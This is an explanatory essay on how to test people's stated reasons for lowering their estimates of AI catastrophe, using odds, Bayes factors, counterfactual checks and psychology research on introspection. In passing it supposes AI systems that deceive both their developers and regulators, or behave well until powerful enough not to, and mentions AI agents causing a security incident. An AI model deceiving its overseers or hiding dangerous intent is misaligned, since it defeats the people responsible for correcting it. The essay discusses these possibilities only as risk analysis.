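# Why people lowered their published estimates of AI catastrophe: testing the stated reasons against the size of the change

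## What a published revision reports, and what may lie behind it

The forecaster Nathan Young (2025) lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 5% to about 1% in the blog post *My AI Vibes are Shifting*. He listed eleven considerations, some of which point towards more risk. For any announcement like this, we can ask whether the listed reasons could justify a change of that size, and whether they caused the change or something else did and the reasons came afterwards.

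Young is one of several forecasters and researchers who have published lower figures since 2020 and explained why. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Many people who aren't specialists now pay attention to such figures. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, his post about the dangers drew over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the percentages as a sudden concern of lawmakers and investors. People who hear that an expert has become less worried will want to know why, and often they have only the expert's own account. Judging that account is separate from judging the estimate, because a number can turn out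 to be right even if the explanation for it is weak.

### What the number means

A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. A revision is a published change in one person's estimate, with figures from before and after. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, notes that no standard method exists for calculating this probability, so each figure rests on the person's own judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make such systems do what people intend (the "alignment" problem), and how well governments will cope.

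Two estimates can be compared only if they refer to the same outcome, by the same date, under the same conditions, and the best-known ones do not. Axios set three side by side. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Only Hubinger's figure has a deadline, and Amodei's outcome need not involve extinction, so these numbers don't show which of the three is most worried.

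An estimate of catastrophe can depend heavily on whether it counts disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their future. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The question in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a survey of the American public, did count it. Someone who expects extinction with 5% probability and disempowerment without extinction with 15% would answer 5% if disempowerment is excluded and 20% if it is included. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of catastrophe either. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sorts the available definitions into four broad approaches, and extinction is only the first.

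Differences in the dates that estimates cover make them just as hard to compare. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people as below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The upper limit is ten times higher for the later date, though the outcome is the same. An estimate with a fixed deadline can also fall simply because less time remains. A reader's comment under the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* imagines a person who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe every year until 2050 and none after that. The total risk is about 22% with 25 years left and about 14% with 15 years left. Published ten years apart, these figures would look like growing optimism, even though the person's views had not changed.

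Conditions are easier to miss, because people often leave them out when they quote a number. Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7% given political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. The two figures are close but rest on nearly opposite assumptions. Survey questions can include conditions too. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) borrowed a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Their audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares name the added condition as one possible cause of the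 gap, along with the fact that people had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* points to another ambiguity. A published figure may express an inside view, which is the estimate from a person's own model of the problem, or an all-things-considered view, which also adjusts for other people's views and the person's own likely errors. Someone who publishes the first in one year and the second in the next will appear to have revised their estimate, even if neither view has changed.

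Even the word "probability" can be understood in different ways. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. You can be 17% sure of rolling a star, because only one side in six certainly has one. A star is 67% plausible, because four sides in six could have one. And it is 33% likely, going by the visible sides alone. Lohn argues that ignorance like that about the hidden sides dominates the AI question, and that some of the disagreement between experts may come from loose terminology. Loose terminology could also produce a revision, if a person takes the question to mean "how likely?" one year and "how sure are you?" the next.

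### What can move the number

A stated reason is a consideration the author gives in writing for the revision. A driver is whatever actually moved the estimate, stated or not. The two may coincide, even when the driver is unflattering. For example, Liam Robins, who works through his estimate claim by claim in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, cites the growing use of AI in warfare under one heading and admits under another that his "vibes" have shifted. The two may also differ without any dishonesty, since people do not fully know what causes their beliefs, and a consideration can be true and relevant without having moved the estimate.

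Eight drivers are worth distinguishing.

- New evidence about the world: Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for extending human oversight to more capable AI systems had worked better than he expected.
- A new argument: Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job, reasons that no single new model will hand its owner a decisive advantage, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.
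- Redefinition, a change in which outcomes count: a commenter in *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* observes that a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System and loses the rest of the reachable universe is plausibly "non-doom", yet it is an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. Anyone who stops counting that future lowers their number and expects exactly what they expected before.
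- Deference, moving towards other people's estimates because they hold them: a researcher whose own model gives 20% learns that respected colleagues say 5%, and publishes 10%.
- Mood: an employee of an AI safety organisation confesses, in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, to having held a figure of 5–15% on "emotional vibes", partly out of a wish for a tolerable position, until a group of OpenAI's AI agents caused a security incident at the company Hugging Face.
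- Steerability impressions, the sense from using or testing current models that they do what people intend: Dalrymple finds today's models more aligned than he had anticipated.
- Personal or professional interest: Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, names salary, equity and an inward-looking workplace as things that could distort the views of someone who joins an AI company.
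- Noise, from rounding or from answering on a different day: a podcast, *Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (2024), gave Young's estimate as 2–9%, a range that leaves several points of slack in any single figure drawn from it.

Noise gets too little attention, though it can shift an estimate by a few percentage points without any reason behind the change. AI Impacts asked people for their p(doom), showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% went up, 15% went down and 65% gave the same answer. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, and although it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, its results looked much like those of the real arguments. People who answered with a slider moved far more in both directions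 than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. People who chose from buttons, which included options of under 1% and 1–5%, gave much lower figures even before they had read an argument. The survey, which Young helped to run, was small and informal, and a professional forecaster's estimates presumably vary less than those of a member of the public who is meeting the question for the first time.

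The event that Kestin and Soares studied shows how hard it is to tell the other causes of a revision apart from the outside. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 33% chose a higher range afterwards, 7% a lower one and 61% the same one. AI itself did not change in that hour. Some people will have learned facts or heard arguments that were new to them. Others may have deferred to the speaker, or felt pressure to report more worry than they had, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge as a possibility. They take the rise in people's confidence as a sign of real belief change. But a listener who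 deferred to a self-assured speaker would probably also have left more confident, so the confidence scores do little to show whether people were persuaded by the arguments or by the speaker's manner.

### When deference and good behaviour count as evidence

Some of these drivers, such as mood and the value of one's shares, are bad grounds for a probability, but deference and impressions of steerability can be informative.

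Other people's conclusions are evidence of what they know. In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird advises people to take their peers' disagreement into account when they act, but to keep a separate record of what they would believe without it, and to say which of the two they are reporting. Carlsmith takes a similar view of his new colleagues at Anthropic. He worries that the company's outlook will influence his own, and he plans to stay in touch with people who see things differently. But he doesn't rule out that what he learns there will bring him closer to his colleagues' views, since he has no strong reason to distrust every conclusion he might reach.

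Deference misleads readers when it goes unstated. Suppose one researcher lowers an estimate after an experiment, and a second lowers theirs because the first did. If the second publishes only a list of technical considerations, a reader will mistake one independent judgement for two. Aird's separate record is meant to prevent this kind of cascade, in which a group grows more certain and more uniform without anyone learning anything further.

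The behaviour of current models is a more ordinary kind of evidence. If training methods had failed to produce systems that follow instructions, that would have been a reason for alarm, so their partial success must be some reason for reassurance. How much depends on whether good behaviour in today's systems carries over to systems much more capable than people. Hubinger, in a comment under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, agrees that current models are quite well aligned but expects the problem to get harder. About ten months later, he was publicly giving extinction a chance of more than 10% within a decade. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes. So people can agree that current models behave well and still give very different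 estimates. An author who reports only that the models behave well leaves out how far they expect that behaviour to carry over, and the size of the revision depends on that.

Double counting usually occurs when the two drivers overlap. Suppose a researcher lowers an estimate after months with a well-behaved model, then lowers it again after three colleagues announce that they have lowered theirs. If the colleagues used the same model and drew the same lesson, one observation has lowered the researcher's estimate twice. Each step looks reasonable alone, so the error is hard to spot in one's own reasoning and nearly impossible to spot in someone else's unless they explain what prompted each step.

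### How the cases were chosen

This section applies the two questions to six cases from 2020 to 2026. Each case has a written explanation, which provides the stated reasons to test, and where possible it also has estimates from before and after the change, so that its size can be checked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an exception, because he reports greater optimism without giving a figure. One case comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. The deadline is explicit in that study, whereas forum comments and blog posts often leave readers to guess both the date and the outcome.

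Choosing cases this way leaves out two groups of people. The first is people who changed their estimates without writing about it, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Someone with a new argument has more to write about than someone whose estimate fell because a frightening year passed without disaster. The written cases therefore probably lean towards revisions with presentable reasons, and towards authors who enjoy examining their own thinking in public.

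The second group is people who never changed their estimates. At the Harvard event, 6 of 89 people lowered their estimates, 29 raised them and 54 kept them the same, so a collection of lowered estimates would have included only the 6. The 54 had heard the same talk and the same objections to it as the people who moved. Similarly, some researchers have watched the same models improve and kept their old figure. A reason therefore cannot by itself explain why one person changed an estimate and another, who knew the reason just as well, did not. It may still be a good reason.

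## How large a change the stated reasons can support

Whether a reason justifies a change in someone's estimate is partly a matter of arithmetic. An invented forecaster, Mira, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% one year and at 5% the next. She gives three reasons: current models follow instructions better than she expected, experiments in overseeing more capable systems went well, and several governments have begun to regulate AI developers. Even if all three are true and relevant, they may be too weak to justify lowering an estimate from 20% to 5%.

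### Odds and Bayes factors

The calculation is easier in odds than in percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and 5% is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With odds, Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability in light of evidence, takes only one step. You divide the old odds of catastrophe by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys.

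Say Mira thinks well-behaved models were 60% likely in a world heading for safety and 40% likely in a world heading for catastrophe. The Bayes factor is 60/40, or 1.5. Her odds of catastrophe fall from 0.25 to 0.167, a probability of 14.3%.

To end at 5%, she must lower her odds from 0.25 to 0.053, a factor of about 4.75. That is modest by everyday standards. Mark Xu estimates how strong the evidence is when a stranger says his name is "Mark Xu". The odds against that name are at least a million to one beforehand, and afterwards most people would accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same name, so the odds have changed by a factor of about 20 million. Raftery (1996) classes factors from 1 to 3 as deserving no more than a bare mention and factors from 3 to 20 as positive evidence, which puts 4.75 near the bottom of the positive range.

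A stranger's name is an easy case, though, because people who are not called Mark Xu almost never say that they are. Evidence about the future of AI is rarely so one-sided. If optimists and pessimists would both have predicted an observation, the factor is close to 1, even if the observation feels reassuring. Many people in both groups would have predicted that today's models would be well behaved.

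### The size test

Suppose the oversight experiments justify lowering the odds by a factor of 1.3 and the new regulation by 1.2. If the three reasons are independent, their factors multiply to 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.34. Dividing Mira's original odds by 2.34 gives odds of 0.107, a probability of 9.7%. Reaching her published 5% would take a further factor of about 2, which none of her stated reasons accounts for.

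The size test compares the factor that a revision requires with the product of the strengths assigned to the stated reasons. The revision passes if the product is large enough. Few authors publish these strengths, although Robins does, so the person applying the test usually has to supply them and should err on the generous side. If Mira's reasons have strengths of 2, 1.6 and 1.5, their product is 4.8, which is large enough for her revision to pass.

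The next step is to check whether those strengths are believable. A factor of 2 for well-behaved models means that Mira thought such behaviour twice as likely on the way to safety as on the way to catastrophe. Someone who expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well could not honestly say that. Two people may still disagree about the factor, but their disagreement will be more specific than one about whether the reasons are "enough".

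Each reason is better measured by its effect on the odds than by a fixed number of percentage points, because the same evidence removes fewer points from a lower estimate. Evidence that divides the odds by 1.5 lowers a 20% estimate to 14.3%, a fall of nearly six points, but lowers a 5% estimate only to 3.4%.

### The branch ceiling

Multiplying the factors assumes that each reason applies to the whole risk, but many apply to only part of it. Suppose 40% of Mira's original risk comes from one pathway, in which a company releases a dangerous system that a competent regulator would have stopped. That pathway accounts for 8 of her 20 percentage points. The other 12 come from elsewhere, for example from futures where a system deceives both the company and the regulator. If regulation closes the first pathway completely and does nothing about the rest, her estimate falls to 12%, so regulation can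 reduce her odds of catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.83.

Even a drop to 12% is slightly too large, because it assumes that every future that would have gone wrong by that route turns out safe. If Mira learns only that no catastrophe will come that way, she should exclude those futures. Of every 100 futures she had imagined, 92 remain and 12 of them are bad, which is about 13%.

The ceiling matters most when an author gives several reasons that all bear on the same pathway. Six encouraging facts about regulation have the same ceiling as one. To reach 5% with reasons of this kind, Mira needs them to completely close pathways that together carry at least 75% of her risk.

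An author can justify a change larger than the ceiling by arguing that a reason applies to several pathways. For instance, regulation that slows development might also give researchers more time to learn how to detect deception. That could be right, but it is a further claim, and readers can't assess it unless the author states it.

### The counterfactual check

Good news can lower an estimate only if not getting that news would have raised it. This is because, by the law of total probability, Mira's estimate before she learns the answer to a question must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thought each answer was.

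Let p be the probability that she gave, in advance, to the good news arriving. With the news she goes to 5%. Without it she would have gone to some other figure, x. So:

0.20 = p × 0.05 + (1 − p) × x

and therefore:

x = (0.20 − 0.05p) / (1 − p)

| How likely she thought the good news was | Her estimate if it had not arrived |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 155%, which is impossible |

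If Mira thought good news and a disappointing year were equally likely, a disappointing year should have raised her estimate to 35%. If she would have stayed at 20%, then either she thought the good news less likely than she says, or it justified a smaller fall in her estimate.

If p is above about 84%, the required figure exceeds 100% and the account becomes incoherent. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Mira originally thought 80 of them were free of catastrophe, and she now thinks 95% of the futures with good news are free of it. If 90 futures had good news, more than 85 would have to be free of catastrophe, but she originally counted only 80. In general, p can't exceed the original probability of no catastrophe divided by the new one, here 0.80/0.95.

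Surprise therefore makes a large revision easier to defend. A forecaster who says the results astonished her would have needed to become only slightly more worried if they hadn't occurred. But she can't attribute a large fall to results that she says she had long predicted. The check seldom exposes an outright contradiction when the starting estimate is low. A fall from 2% to 0.5%, for example, stays coherent until p, the probability she gave the results beforehand, passes 98%. The check still shows what her estimate should have become without those results, which is 3.5% at even odds, and she can be asked whether she would have accepted that figure.

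*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptical and concerned participants by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptic who ran a version of this check unprompted. The sceptic guessed that events in the following seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and proposed raising it tenfold. The reasoning is sound unless seven quiet years would have lowered the forecast enough to balance the expected rise. People who lower their estimates could ask whether they had been expecting to become less worried and, if so, why they had not lowered their estimates sooner.

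### Value of information

Before the year began, Mira could also have asked how much learning the answer to a particular question was likely to change her belief. The value of information is the expected size of that change. It has to ignore direction because, by the law of total probability, the expected rises and falls cancel out.

If Mira gives good news a 50% chance, her estimate will end up either 15 percentage points lower or 15 points higher, so she expects it to move by 15 points. If she gives good news only a 10% chance, her estimate has a 10% chance of falling 15 points and a 90% chance of rising 1.7 points, so she expects it to move by just 3 points on average. In both cases, good news lowers her estimate to 5%. A question can therefore have a low value beforehand and still justify a large revision, provided the answer was a surprise.

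Rosenberg and colleagues considered several ways to measure the change and settled on a logarithmic one. Write U for the catastrophe and c for a "yes" to the question:

Value of information = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another. For a yes-or-no event it is:

D(q, r) = q × log(q/r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

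A question's value cannot exceed what someone would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will happen, which is very little for a person who is already nearly certain. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose estimate is one in a million. By their own estimate, that person has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that takes them to 0.1%. To compare people with very different starting points, the paper therefore expresses each question's value as a percentage of the maximum for that person.

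On that scale, a question that is equally likely to move Mira to 5% or 35% scores about 15% of the maximum. When McCaslin and colleagues had eight skilled forecasters rate questions about AI extinction, the most informative question in their main comparison was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It averaged 6.3%, and the next best averaged 3.6%. The comparison is loose because the forecasters were few, worked fast and mostly doubted the risk. But if questions that researchers designed to be informative score so low, a single foreseeable development that lowers someone's estimate from 20% to 5% would be unusual, and an author who cites one should explain why it was so informative.

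### Overlap, order, rounding and old news

The factors can be multiplied only if the reasons are independent. Mira's well-behaved models and her successful oversight experiments may both reflect that current training methods work on current systems. Once she has counted the good behaviour, she may learn little more from the experiments, and their factor might shrink from 1.3 to 1.05. The product would then drop to 1.89, and her estimate would fall only to 11.7%. Likewise, in the Xu example, hearing the stranger repeat his name to the next guest adds almost no evidence.

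Reasons can also strengthen each other. A method for detecting deception may do little good if no company has to use it, and a law requiring such a method is useless until one exists. The two might be worth a lot together even though each looks weak when judged separately. McCaslin and colleagues point out that you can't tell whether the joint value of two conditions is equal to, more than, or less than the sum of their separate values without knowing how the conditions are related. A list of separate reasons usually leaves this out, so the size test may overstate or understate how large a change Mira's reasons can support.

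The number of points each reason contributes to the fall from 20% to 9.7% depends on the order in which the reasons are counted. Counting the well-behaved models first lowers the estimate from 20% to 14.3%, a fall of 5.7 points. Counting them last lowers it from 13.8% to 9.7%, a fall of 4.2 points. Their Bayes factor is 1.5 in both cases.

Economists meet this problem whenever they divide an outcome among causes whose separate effects do not add up to the total. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. Mira's three reasons can be ordered in six ways. The averages are 4.9 points for the well-behaved models, 3.2 for the oversight experiments and 2.2 for the regulation, and they sum to the whole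 fall.

Averaging matters more when either of two reasons would have been enough. Suppose Mira believes that either a binding treaty or a reliable alignment method would bring the risk to 5% on its own, and both arrive. Removing either one leaves her estimate at 5%, so removing them one at a time suggests that neither mattered. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) discusses Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus independently. Either man's work would have been enough, and the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. It also splits the effect equally when two factors have an effect only in combination. This is a sensible convention for sharing credit, but it can't show which reason Mira had in mind when she changed her number.

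People give round estimates, such as 5% or 20%. If Mira rounds to the nearest five points, her 20% could stand for anything from 17.5% to 22.5%, and her 5% for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. Her odds could then have fallen by a factor as low as 2.6 or as high as 11. Her reasons support a factor of 2.34, which is close to the low end. Rounding alone could explain a factor of up to about 1.8, slightly less than the factor of 2 that her reasons leave unexplained. Rounding matters more for small estimates. Someone who rounds to the nearest point would report both 0.6% and 1.4% as 1%, though their odds differ by a factor of more than 2.

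A fact that Mira had already counted when she said 20% can't explain why she now says 5%, so its Bayes factor for the change is 1. Suppose the regulation on her list was in force, and she had taken it into account, before her first estimate. Without it, her reasons multiply to 1.95, which lowers her estimate only to 11.4%. Lists of reasons for optimism often contain such facts, since an author explaining a current estimate will naturally include everything that helps explain why it is low, whether or not it explains why the estimate fell.

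People sometimes revise an estimate because of an old fact that they had not known or had not considered. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues raised a forecast partly because they had at first given too little thought to part of the question's definition, which counted a collapse that led to extinction after 2100. The forecaster was correcting a mistake, and a correction can be of any size. The counterfactual check does not apply to it in the usual way, because the earlier figure was not a proper average of what the person might come to think. Authors who are correcting themselves should say so, or readers will look for events large enough to explain the change.

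### Beliefs that move too much

All of these checks need a list of reasons. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only the estimates. Someone who changes their mind a great deal should, on average, be becoming more certain. A person whose estimate swings back and forth for years and ends where it began has changed their mind a great deal without becoming more certain.

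Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence is about and however it arrives.

Mira's case illustrates the equality. Suppose she had even odds of ending the year at 5% or 35%. Either way, her estimate would move 15 points, and the square of 0.15 is 0.0225. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16. Ending at 5% would reduce it by 0.1125 and ending at 35% would increase it by 0.0675, so the average reduction is also 0.0225.

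The equality holds only on average, so the test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a person updates correctly, a forecast that starts at 50% and continues until the truth is known will have total movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time. From simulations, they suspect that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. For a forecast that starts at 20%, their formula puts the provable cut-off at about 2.2. Mira would have to move between 20% and 5% nearly a hundred times to exceed it. A single published revision, with one figure before and one after, is far too little data for this test.

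The test can detect excess movement when it is applied to many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to the probabilities that more than three thousand forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gains in certainty warranted. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a lasting trait. Random reporting error is an unlikely explanation for the excess, because it would have to be large enough to spread reports of a 50% belief across a range almost 50 points wide. Prices in a large sports-betting market, by contrast, moved by about the right amount once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

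These forecasters were answering questions that would soon have definite answers. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes in the same way, so the people who make them are unlikely to be steadier. But the test misses some serious faults. Someone who ignores a piece of evidence can pass it, because their numbers match those of a careful person who never saw that evidence. Someone who responds correctly to evidence, given a mistaken view of the world, can also pass.

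### Passing and failing

If Mira's reasons reach a factor of 4.75 at believable strengths, they could have justified the fall, but they may not have caused it. The figures and the list would be the same if she had followed her colleagues and thought of the oversight experiments afterwards. The counterfactual check helps a little more, because she has to consider what she would have said after a bad year, but her answer is a guess about herself, made after the event.

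A failure could also mean either that something unlisted moved Mira, such as mood or other people's opinions, or that she responded too strongly to the reasons she listed. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Mira's evidence is all weak. If she treated factors of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 as though they were 2.1, 1.6 and 1.4, she would arrive at almost exactly 5% without any other influence. Her explanation would then be a truthful account of what moved her, but the change would still be larger than her reasons support.

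Or Mira may have left out some of her reasons. Eight more, each worth a factor of only 1.1, would close the gap in her account.

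## What experiments show about stated reasons, mood and other people's opinions

We could ask Mira why she changed her estimate. Psychologists have tested how accurate such answers are by influencing people's judgements in a known way and then asking them to explain those judgements.

### Giving reasons without knowing the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before choosing. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it.

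A reason can be true and still fail to explain a choice. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were expected to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, learning the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Tide was just as well known to students who had not learned the pair, so that cannot explain the difference.

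People also report influences that had no effect. In one experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. So a forecaster who blames a revision on mood may also be wrong, even though that sounds more candid than giving technical reasons.

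Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who saw no application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For intelligence, where people commonly know which details should count, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts were inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

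People who write about AI risk know which reasons should affect an estimate, so a researcher who feels less worried can cite progress in oversight and regulation from general knowledge of the field. A colleague could list much the same reasons for her. Nisbett and Wilson propose that an explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They also speculate about which causes people tend to miss. One is the absence of an event, such as a year without an AI disaster. Another is a cause that seems too small for its effect. An author whose estimate fell from 20% to 5% may expect the reasons to be weighty, and so overlook a reassuring conversation or the order in which she read two papers.

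The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that their prompts were often only one cause among several. If a prompt raises the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have given it anyway, and their own explanations may be right. The psychologists Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes.

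Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, used a method called choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The wording of these explanations differed very little from that of explanations for real choices. Fluency and detail are therefore poor guides to whether an explanation is true. However, participants chose between strangers' faces in seconds and had little at stake, whereas many forecasters have defended their estimates for years and would notice if somebody swapped them.

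### Forgetting the earlier opinion

To explain a revision, a person also has to remember what they used to think. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson recount, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three with a fourth student, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued against them. Opponents of busing became much more favourable to it, and most supporters came to oppose it.

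The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. On average, the former supporters remembered having been against busing all along. No student said the discussion had changed their mind.

A forecaster in the same position would not announce a revision, because she would believe she had always held her new view. If she did announce one, she might misstate her earlier estimate. The "before" figure is much more trustworthy if it comes from a dated document.

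### When people's accounts are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that many of these experiments had asked people for information they never had. A student who named Tide could remember her own thoughts, but she could only guess how her answer differed from those of students who had not learned the word pair. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks a specific question soon afterwards. If the question is vague or late, people fill the gaps by inference.

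Reports made under good conditions can be very accurate. Ericsson and Simon review one set of card-sorting experiments in which participants stated a rule before placing each card, then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They accept that even good reports leave things out, especially steps that have become automatic through repetition.

People usually explain a changed catastrophe estimate under conditions that make accurate recall difficult. The change may have taken a year, and they answer a broad question, "why am I less worried?", long after forgetting many of the relevant thoughts. An account of a particular episode deserves more trust. For example, a forecaster might recall reading one oversight result in March, halving her estimate of the risk from undetected deception that evening, and writing down the new total. Ericsson and Simon similarly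 distinguish between a person who merely agrees that she used intermediate goals to solve a problem and one who can name goals that fit the other evidence.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. The two sides still agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their plans, current sensations and focus of attention, which are the things Ericsson and Simon expect people to report well. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn conclude that failures of self-knowledge arise more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because people push unwelcome thoughts away.

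Experts who make the same kind of judgement many times offer a fairer test, because researchers can calculate how much each factor affected their judgements. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies, each described by the same eleven factors. One broker had chosen the factors himself and given an elaborate reason for each. Only six of them significantly affected his ratings on their own, although some of the others mattered in combination.

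Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors by how much he thought each had influenced him. By one statistical measure, the first broker's answers were extremely close to his actual weights and the second broker's were less close. By another measure, both were far off. Slovic preferred the first measure partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weighting. They may have it, but a measure chosen partly for that reason can't prove that they do.

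Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded in a 1971 review that there were serious discrepancies between the weights judges said they gave to different factors and the weights their judgements implied. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978), a review of ways to measure what people value, rejected that conclusion and cited many newer studies in which the two sets of weights agreed well. Nisbett and Wilson had already noticed some agreement in the older studies but attributed it to training. Stockbrokers learn which factors should matter, so a broker might describe his own weights correctly by reciting what he was taught. Nisbett and Wilson suggest testing this by also asking him how a neighbouring broker weighs the factors, then checking whether his account of himself predicts his own ratings better than his account of his neighbour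 does.

Researchers have much less data on a catastrophe estimate. Mira revised hers once, so they can't compare her responses across 128 versions of her year. Even if she knows how much weight she generally gives to regulation, she may not know whether it caused this revision.

### Mood, and estimates from the gut

A change of mood can alter an estimate of risk without any new information about that risk. Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, gave students a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event, then asked them how common various dangers were. The report raised their estimates for all the dangers, including those unrelated to the story. A report of a happy event lowered them by a comparable amount.

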